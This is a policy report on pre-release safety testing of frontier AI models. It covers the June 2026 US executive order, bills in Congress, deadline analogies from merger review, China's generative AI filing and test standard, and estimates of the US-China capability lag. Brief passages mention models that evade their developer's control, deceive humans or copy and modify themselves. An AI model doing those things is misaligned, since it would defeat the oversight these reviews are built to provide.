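The executive order of 2 June 2026 leaves most of these choices open. Twelve days earlier, Trump had cancelled the signing of a draft that Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls nearly identical to the final order. The main reported change was the length of the review. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues at the law firm Fenwick write in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that it fell from 90 days in the original proposal to 30 in the signed version. For the developer in the earlier example, which needs 40 days for its own preparations, that cuts the added delay from 50 days to none.

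That comparison makes the final text look a little faster than it is, because the 30 days come before a release to partners, and the public gets the model later. The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), refers to access for up to 30 days before developers plan to release a model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Hayes and colleagues therefore warn that the delay to the open market can exceed 30 days. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days with selected companies. A full 30-day review followed by a preview of that length would take 43 days, so the developer with 40 days of preparation would launch three days late. Anthropic limited Mythos to partners for 63 days before it offered the public a comparable model. A 30-day review beforehand would bring the total to 93 days, although Anthropic chose the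 long partner stage itself. In the May draft, the government and the partners seem to have shared a single period before release, so the real cut may have been smaller than the change from 90 days to 30 suggests.

Before the 30 days begin, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its hacking ability. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order sets no timelines for the government's responses. It adds that developers may learn little about how the government evaluated their model and have limited ability to challenge the designation. A developer can ask about a model that is still in development, which should help, but the government could take three months to answer without violating the order.

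The order gives the government no power to hold back a model, so it has no rule for pausing the clock or for what happens on day 31. A developer can decline to take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that a company that declines may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as a trusted partner. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer can't sue over a late answer.

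A binding window would need a statute. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a compulsory permit without existing statutory authority or a new act of Congress, and that courts would have stopped him immediately if he had tried. That may be too confident, because, as Wilson Sonsini pointed out, the ban on licensing in Trump's order doesn't mention export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Fable 5 ten days after he signed it. If the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is right that the voluntary programme was already a licensing regime in practice, developers faced a continued hold with no deadline, which is worse for them than most of the proposed mandatory schemes.

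The order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was final. The White House had still not published it on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The UK AI Security Institute also tests American models before release. If it had to wait for the US review to finish, the two reviews would run one after the other, which could delay releases further.

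### The proposals in Congress

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed the simplest version of deemed approval, a mandatory CAISI evaluation with a deadline. The requirement would begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, and the rules would define when a later version of a model needed another evaluation.

But CAISI could not block a model under this plan, even if it finished on time and found something alarming. It would recommend changes, and the developer could decline them but would publish the findings and its response. The Institute for Security and Technology compares the arrangement to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". The deadline would only limit how long the developer has to wait for the recommendations.

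Three bills go further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, is a licensing bill that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator is slow, the model would normally stay on hold, unless the law adds a deadline with a different consequence.

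Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work permanently inside the companies and test models against federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Having evaluators on site could cut the wait for a tester almost to zero. However, they would also test models before the companies used them internally. If researchers can't use a new model until the evaluators have finished, the wait delays development as well as release, and a review window would have to cover that stage too. Another provision would let CAISI enforce limits on how fast capabilities grow. A review deadline would not limit that delay, because the provision would slow development deliberately.

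Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. At a pace of six releases every three months, 36 models would come out before then. The delay would at least give CAISI time to hire. But emergency powers to halt a model would begin almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes these as targeted powers for a "serious and immediate danger".

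The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The version introduced in July covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on that version, describes it as mainly a law about visibility, with independent audits, incident reports and an emergency power. Trahan's later revision keeps a power to block dangerous models and no longer overrides stronger state laws.

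Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. It would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products and let the government block certain unsafe models, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a block in federal court. In September the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power to give the government.

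Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, reverses who has to go to court. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would decide "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

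The threshold is high as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. In the example of the eight-week biology test, a reviewer who had finished only half the test by day 30 could hardly meet that standard. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk, but that period would start only when they completed their assessment.

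| Proposal | Who tests | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer volunteers | Nothing in the order itself |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | An unfinished evaluation, but only until the deadline |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet federal standards, or a decision by the Commerce Secretary |
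| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | A government block on a dangerous model |
| Senate draft | In dispute | A government decision, which the company can challenge in court |
| Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A court order, which the Commerce Department has to request |

Debate over these proposals has mostly been about who can block a model, and much less about how quickly they must decide. The speed of the decision may matter more to a developer worried about delay, because most models will presumably pass, and the power to block would affect those models only by delaying their release until the decision is made.

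### Deadlines for mergers and foreign investment

American merger law limits how long regulators can delay a deal without going to court. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies can complete the deal. If either agency wants to know more, it sends a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have complied. After that, the agency has to persuade a court to stop the merger.

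The agencies have sent second requests for about 2% to 3% of reported deals in recent years, so nearly everyone gets an answer within a month or so. The 30-day limit means very little for the rest. Gathering the documents takes months, and companies often agree to wait longer because they would rather negotiate than be sued. These investigations can easily last about a year.

Extensions are much more common in national security reviews. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that examines foreign purchases of American businesses, has 45 days for a first review and normally another 45 for an investigation. More than half of the full notices filed in 2022 and 2023 went on to an investigation. Companies that run out of time often withdraw their notice and file it again, which starts a new 45-day review.

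If a reviewer could extend a 30-day window for AI models once, by another 30 days, and did so for 3% of them, the average limit would be about 31 days. At 55%, it would be almost 47 days. The higher rate seems more realistic for frontier models, because a testing law would cover models because they might be dangerous, and some of the relevant tests take longer than a month. Merger law, by contrast, covers deals mainly because of their size, and most large deals do not threaten competition.

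### Does deemed approval discipline the regulator?

A regulator usually gets less blame for delay than for a harmful approval. Deemed approval makes delay riskier for the agency, because a model is approved automatically if the deadline passes without a decision. If that model then causes harm, the agency has to explain why it didn't finish its review. It therefore has good reason to ask for staff early, run the most important tests first and tell the developer about problems before the last week.

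A deadline also makes it harder to block a company by doing nothing. If a model stays on hold until officials approve it, they could keep an unpopular company waiting for months without ever refusing it, the kind of favouritism the Center for American Progress fears. If a missed deadline counts as approval, they would have to refuse openly, and the company could then make them defend their reasons in court. The Institute for Security and Technology, which criticises OpenAI's plan on other grounds, accepts the real value of not placing a single government censor between a company and release.

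The main objection to a fixed window, CAISI's limited capacity, still stands. CAISI would fully test a model that arrived alone, but if six arrived together, it might leave some untested. Developers could exploit this by submitting just after their competitors, or by sending an essential document on day 25. A company that expects its model to fail would gain the most from using up the review time.

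The obvious way to handle incomplete applications is a clock stop, and the history of thalidomide supports having one. Each time Frances Kelsey found the manufacturer's application incomplete, the 60-day review period under the 1938 law began again. If she had not been able to restart it, the drug would probably have gone on sale in the United States.

But a reviewer can abuse the power to stop the clock by repeatedly asking for more documents. A law could limit this by publishing a list of what a complete submission contains and giving the reviewer perhaps five working days to say what is missing. After that, the clock would stop only for items on the list, or if the developer replaced the model with a substantially different version. The law would also have to allow for unexpected test results, because a reviewer who finds a new ability will need information that nobody thought to put on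 the list.

To deal with overload at CAISI, the Institute for Security and Technology proposes either matching the agency's funding to the number of evaluations or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension. One 30-day extension would allow enough time for the eight-week biology test, with four days to spare. The law would have to cap the number of extensions, because a reviewer that could renew them freely could delay a release indefinitely. Requiring a senior official to justify each extension in writing would discourage routine use. Congress could also copy the financial pressure on the FDA by making CAISI refund part of the developer's fee when a review is late, but that would take money from an agency that may be late because it has too few staff.

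Deemed approval could also lead to more refusals if the reviewer has the power to block. An official with an unfinished test on day 29 can avoid blame by objecting. The official could instead approve in a hurry, which may have led to more safety problems at the FDA. Making the reviewer go to court would prevent lazy refusals, but it would also block honest ones if the judge demanded proof of danger that only the finished test could supply. The fix is to let the judge grant one short hold, 26 days in the biology example, if the reviewer shows that the test is relevant, started promptly and has a firm end date.

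A law could set different defaults for different models. Models that run on the developer's own servers could go on sale at the deadline while testing continued, if the developer had to withdraw any that failed. The law could hold open-weight models until testing was complete.

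## What does China require before a generative AI service is launched?

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to satisfy a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. The check is mandatory and has no published deadline, so on paper it is harder on developers than most of the bills in Congress. Chinese developers have still stayed within months of American ones. Supporters of testing can cite that record, but the Chinese check mostly concerns political and social content and does not cover most research.

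### Who has to file

The national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures took effect on 15 August. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC.

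That phrase is broader than it sounds. In *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, the lawyers 李 and 徐 quote an older rule that applies it to chat rooms, short videos, information sharing and any other channel through which the public can express opinions. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, found that the phrase covers all typical public chatbots and image generators, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

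The main exemption is for anything a company doesn't offer to the public in mainland China. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023) explains that the agencies added it after public comments on their April draft, and that it frees research, development and internal use from the measures. A Chinese developer can therefore train a model and use it to build the next one without filing anything.

Enforcement had begun by 31 July 2023, when a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services and told the developers that they lacked the permits China requires, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023).

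Later rules have added to the filing duty without replacing it. A survey by the law firm Han Kun (2026) lists a duty to label AI-generated content, in force since September 2025, and rules on humanlike AI companions, in force since July 2026. Providers of companion services must send the provincial regulator a security assessment at launch, and another when the service reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. Ordinary work assistants are exempt.

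A third addition does apply to research. Since March 2026, companies and universities have needed an ethics review for AI projects that may pose ethical risks. Outside experts must conduct a second review of three kinds: human-machine systems that strongly affect emotions or health, algorithms that can steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision systems for safety-sensitive settings. A company can skip the second review if it has already filed the system with the CAC and the filing included an ethics review.

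### From self-assessment to a filing number

Generative AI products go through two filings, according to *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The first, for algorithms, dates from the rules on recommendation systems and is largely a formality. The second is specific to generative AI, and officials test the model themselves as part of it.

广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the city of Guangzhou's industry bureau, sets out the second filing in six steps:

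1. The company notifies the provincial branch of the CAC and gets a form.
2. It gathers the material that the form asks for.
3. It assesses the model in-house, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It sends the documents and accounts to the provincial branch.
5. The province reviews the documents and tests the model. If it is satisfied, it passes the case to the national CAC. If not, the company changes the documents or the model and tries again.
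6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and does its own technical review. It then either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

The documents include the security assessment, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for people who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must also supply one test account with its moderation filters on and another with them off, so officials can see both what a user would see and what the model produces without the filters, a distinction that also matters to American testers.

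Nobody outside the process knows exactly what officials ask the models. The Chinese lawyers Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024 agreed that content is the top priority. Some said the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing. The lawyers contradicted one another on other points, including whether provinces run their own tests or just forward the paperwork, and said the procedure kept changing.

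Scholars disagree about whether this is a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang describes firms as merely registering their assessments with local offices, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou guide fits Sheehan's account better, since a company gets no number until both levels of government are satisfied. Repeated attempts can delay a launch, although one of Bit Wise's lawyers said a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and resubmit.

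### Thirty-one risks and a 90% pass mark

The in-house assessment follows *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that TC260, a government standards committee, published in February 2024. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard based on that document, took effect on 1 November 2025. Both list the same 31 risks. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk.

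| Category | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, privacy, harm to health | 20 |
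| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The minimums total 1,130 questions, 850 of them in the first two categories. The developer may choose how to fill the rest of the bank.

Under the 2024 document, the developer draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. The developer does this three times, once each with human reviewers, keywords and an automatic classifier checking the answers. Two further banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. The first contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300. The second contains questions it should answer, and it may refuse at most 5% of a sample of 300. The second bank has to cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model can't pass by refusing to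 discuss China.

China also sets requirements for training data. A developer can't use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". In a manual check of at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished data, at least 96% must be clean.

The 2025 standard keeps the 90% mark and the sizes of the question banks. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, reports that it also keeps the refusal rates. The standard is formally a recommendation, as Bit Wise points out in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, although it may bind developers in practice. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance help, says that provincial regulators often want more than the standard requires. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

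Developers nearly always run these tests themselves, and companies may be able to fake some of the paperwork, for instance by concealing what they trained on. The American research centre CSET, which translated the standard, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts when competition is so fierce. The officials' own tests help guard against faked results about the model's answers, but they can't reveal much about its training data.

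The slow parts are preparing the documents and data, waiting for two levels of officials, and retraining after an unsatisfactory round. The required tests add little time, because question sets of this size run within hours.

### Approval times and filing counts

The Guangzhou guide gives no time limit for either review. The CAC announces how many services have passed, but not when they applied or how many are still waiting.

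According to Asian Legal Business, the first eight companies and institutions to be approved, including Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime, opened their models to the public at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect on 15 August. We can infer little about a normal review from this, because the eight had known the draft rules since April and officials may have started testing their models well before the measures took effect.

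Consultancies give much longer estimates. AppInChina's *What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?* gives a figure of up to 40 working days, about eight weeks, but that is for the easier algorithm filing. Tech Jack Solutions says that consultation before the formal submission adds one to three months. Both firms sell help with filing, so they have some reason to make it sound laborious, and neither names a model that took that long. If a newcomer spent two months on consultation and two in review, it would lose between a quarter and two fifths of a model's useful life of 10 to 15 months.

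The number of filings is much better documented.

| Period | Services filed | Total at end of period | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 |

Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) gives the total for 2023. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give the totals for 2024 and 2025. The latest totals are from the CAC's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), which still cites the 2023 measures as the basis for filing.

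The monthly average rose from about 20 filings in 2024 to about 50 in 2026, but this doesn't show how long the regulator takes to approve each service. The news outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that around 45% of China's 305 models had filed successfully. Some of the rest may have been stuck in review, but research institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

The "applications registered" are products that use an already filed model, usually through an API. They go through a lighter procedure that doesn't require a security assessment report. In September and October 2026, 224 products used this procedure and 133 went through the full filing. The lighter procedure reduces the workload of the CAC, which was struggling to keep up in 2024, according to one lawyer who spoke to Bit Wise.

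New versions of a filed model may be even easier to release. Under the 2025 standard, developers should repeat their in-house assessment after "important" updates, but the standard doesn't define "important". In the same two months of 2026, the CAC reported a filing change for only one of more than 1,100 services. Chinese companies release new versions constantly, so most updates probably go out without another full government review, unless companies file them as new services.

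### Cyberattack and biology

The 31 risks don't include a model's ability to hack computers or help build a biological weapon, though a question about making a bomb could come under terrorism or harm to health. The tests check a model's answers to questions, so they can't measure what an AI agent could do to a real network. They also don't require anyone to try to trick the model.

The 2024 document contains one sentence on such dangers. It tells providers to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that someone uses AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It sets no test for these dangers. Bit Wise reports that the draft of the national standard dropped the sentence.

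The pass mark would also be too lenient for tests of dangerous capabilities. A model can pass even if 100 of its 1,000 answers are objectionable. That may be tolerable when the answers are insults about someone's home province, but one helpful answer about growing a virus could be enough to cause a disaster.

China released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025, according to *人工智能月刊* (2025), a newsletter from the law firm 植德律师事务所. CAICT, a state research institute, has launched a round of safety evaluations for 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The ethics reviews that began in March 2026 come closest to a legal check on dangerous abilities, at least for highly autonomous systems. But none of China's main AI rules, as Han Kun describes them, requires a test for cyberattack or biological weapons abilities before launch.

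### Downloadable weights and launches abroad

The Interim Measures regulate services, and a file of model weights is not obviously one. The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." Posting weights for download involves neither kind of interface, though officials could interpret the "etc." to include it. A company that uses those weights to build a chatbot for the Chinese public, however, has to file or register it.

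The rule on foreign models has caused more confusion. The 2024 document said that anyone building on another company's foundation model must use one already filed in China. Some people read this as a ban on models such as Meta's Llama 3, though some Chinese lawyers thought that enough retraining would make a foreign model acceptable. The draft national standard removed the clause.

A launch abroad needs no filing either, because the measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. For example, a provider that sells access to Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only to American customers doesn't need a filing number from the CAC. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may launch overseas first while they wait for approval at home.

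Chinese export law is a separate obstacle. A developer needs a licence from the provincial commerce department to export certain restricted technologies, several of which Han Kun considers closely related to generative AI. Han Kun warns that licensing Chinese-trained weights to a foreign company, or moving a whole research team abroad, may count as an export even if no source code changes hands. The licence requirement protects Chinese technology and doesn't involve a safety test.

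Foreign companies must file when they enter the Chinese market. Apple Intelligence, for example, completed a filing in November 2026 to add tablets and laptops, according to a headline listed in 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). Its Chinese rivals must file as well, so the requirement in itself gives them no head start over Apple in China.

### Does China's record answer the argument about delay?

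Chinese companies must pass a government check before launch, yet since 2023 their models have come to handle more than half of the tokens on OpenRouter. On a generous reading, this refutes the broadest form of the opponents' case, that any compulsory check before launch is enough to ruin a country's AI industry. China's check is in some ways harsher than the American proposals. It has no deadline, the authorities can send a model back any number of times, and the same government writes the rules, tests the model and decides whether it can launch.

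However, nobody can observe whether China would have done even better without the filing system. Companies that gave up waiting don't appear in the CAC's figures. The popularity of Chinese models abroad is particularly weak evidence, because it depends on low prices and open weights, and foreign customers can use the models without Chinese approval.

The biggest weakness in the comparison is that China's filing system barely affects the work that determines who leads. It causes a release delay in one market and almost no development delay, since researchers can use an unfiled model from the day it exists. The draft SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test a model before the developer's own staff could use it, and China's experience doesn't show what effect that would have.

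It is harder to judge whether China is more lenient with its leading companies. Baidu, Alibaba and MiniMax helped draft both versions of the standard, and DeepSeek helped with the second. Large companies were among the first to get approval, and if most updates don't need a new review, companies that already have a filed chatbot benefit more than newcomers. But large companies also have whole teams working on content control, so they may be better prepared. Settling the question would require comparing how long large and small companies waited between applying and getting their numbers, and the CAC doesn't publish either date.

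The opponents' fourth claim, that rivals face no comparable delay, is only partly right. Chinese developers have to wait for their government before they can serve the public at home, and some may wait for months. But Chinese law does not yet require a test of whether their models can hack or help make weapons, so if the United States required one, its developers would bear a burden that Chinese developers don't.

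## How far ahead are American developers, and how is the lead measured?

The size of the American lead affects how much it matters if American developers have to wait and Chinese ones don't. People usually measure the lead as the number of months between the first American model to reach some level of ability and the first Chinese model to match it. In the summer of 2026, published estimates ranged from a few weeks to eight months.

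### From scores to months

The first step is to put every model on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score, so it can compare models released years apart. CAISI has a similar index. Both use item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In CAISI's version,

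p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

The second step is to compare dates. The Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for it on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, had scored slightly lower. The first American model to exceed 155.5 was GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, which puts K3 133 days, or 4.4 months, behind.

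However, K3's score was much closer to the February model's. Interpolating between the two American models gives 5.3 months, and comparing trend lines through each country's best models gives 6.1. These estimates come from the same index and differ by 1.7 months.

The score is also uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 4.3-point interval corresponds to about 3.7 months of progress.

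These figures all measure past gaps. Another measure is how long China will need to match today's best American model. By extending the Chinese trend, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos was announced, with a 90% range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. This is closer to what a policymaker wants to know, but it is a forecast, and it relies on an estimated score for Mythos.

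News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead, which means little without knowing how fast scores rise. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap had shrunk to 2.7% by March 2026. K3's 155.5 is also only 2.8% below the 160 that scaling01 gives for Fable 5, but at 14 points a year, gaining those 4.5 points takes nearly four months. Even GPT-4, from March 2023, is only about a fifth below Fable 5 on this scale.

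### Estimates from 2024 to late 2026

Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. The longest gap probably dates from 2024, when Chinese developers were still catching up with GPT-4.

In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28 points. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of completing a task, so on a task that V4 Pro completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

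CAISI gave no error range for its eight-month estimate. If American models gained those 460 points at a steady rate, the 28-point random error in the score corresponds to about two weeks, so it adds much less uncertainty than the choice of tests.

The next leading Chinese model was closer. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer simulated networks. It also warns that its setup probably underestimates open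 models slightly.

K3 then persuaded some observers that the lead was gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted K3's arrival with earlier estimates of a six- to 12-month lead, and Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who wrote that China had caught up. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From those scores, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 using trend lines. Mowshowitz disagreed in *On Kimi K3*, putting the lag at four months or more, with a median guess of six.

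The table lists these estimates in order, along with one for open-weight models from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

| Period | What the estimate compares | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models | 7 on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January–September 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 10 | AISI |
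| January–May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking only | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 6.1 | scaling01 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 2.9 | scaling01 |

The lead seems to have shortened between 2024 and July 2026, though not steadily. Edwards and Emberson found a lead of four months for open models, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI found in October 2025.

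It is less clear how the gap changed after July. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%. The Chinese state owns China Daily, and its figure is also a percentage rather than a length of time. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported a concern that Chinese models might instead fall up to nine months behind.

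Each month of lead also means a larger gap in capability than it used to. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that the best models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months behind the leader can complete tasks only about a third as long.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement about K3. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index, by scaling01's count, and K3 is strong at both. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 came first in a human-preference ranking of web-page code. But K3 scored about 39% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, while some American models scored close to 90%.

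K3 was also well behind in hacking, the ability that worries Washington most. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. The assessment does not estimate the gap in months.

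Developers can also tune a model to well-known benchmarks, or report only those on which it does well. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about two months behind, not eight. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some of the test questions were not public. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On three public mathematics tests, V4 Pro was within three points of GPT-5.5, probably because both scored close to the maximum.

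The gap may be larger on unfamiliar office work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, the best American model passed 10.8% of attempts, the best Chinese model passed 1.6%, and K3 passed none. These results are only suggestive, because Surge AI sells training data and several American models also did badly.

Every figure in the table depends on models that outsiders could test, which may not be American developers' best. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos in February, but the public didn't get a comparable model until June. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, although Moonshot said it would publish K3's weights within two weeks of announcing it. In scaling01's view, more thorough safety testing by American developers could add another month to the true lead. Because the figures use public release dates, postponing an American release also shortens the measured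 lead, even if Chinese researchers have gained nothing.

Some of China's progress may depend on distilling American models, which means training weaker models on their outputs. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. Anthropic has reported such extraction several times, but scaling01 notes that nobody knows how much it helps. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this dependence makes the present lag less important than what the lag would be if American companies slowed down.

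### Computing capacity

The American lead in computing capacity is much larger and easier to see. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy to do the same work.

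That comparison covers only two buildings, but spending also suggests that American developers have more computing power. In one year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. A developer with less computing power can't run as many experiments, train as large a model or serve as many users. Even if a Chinese model matches an American one on a benchmark, its developer may still be able to run far fewer copies of it.

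American export controls are one reason for the gap. Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider licences case by case for Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell line, but kept Blackwell chips off limits. Ahmed's November article still ranked the controls among the main pressures on Chinese developers. Smugglers also get around the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

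### Adoption, military use and research

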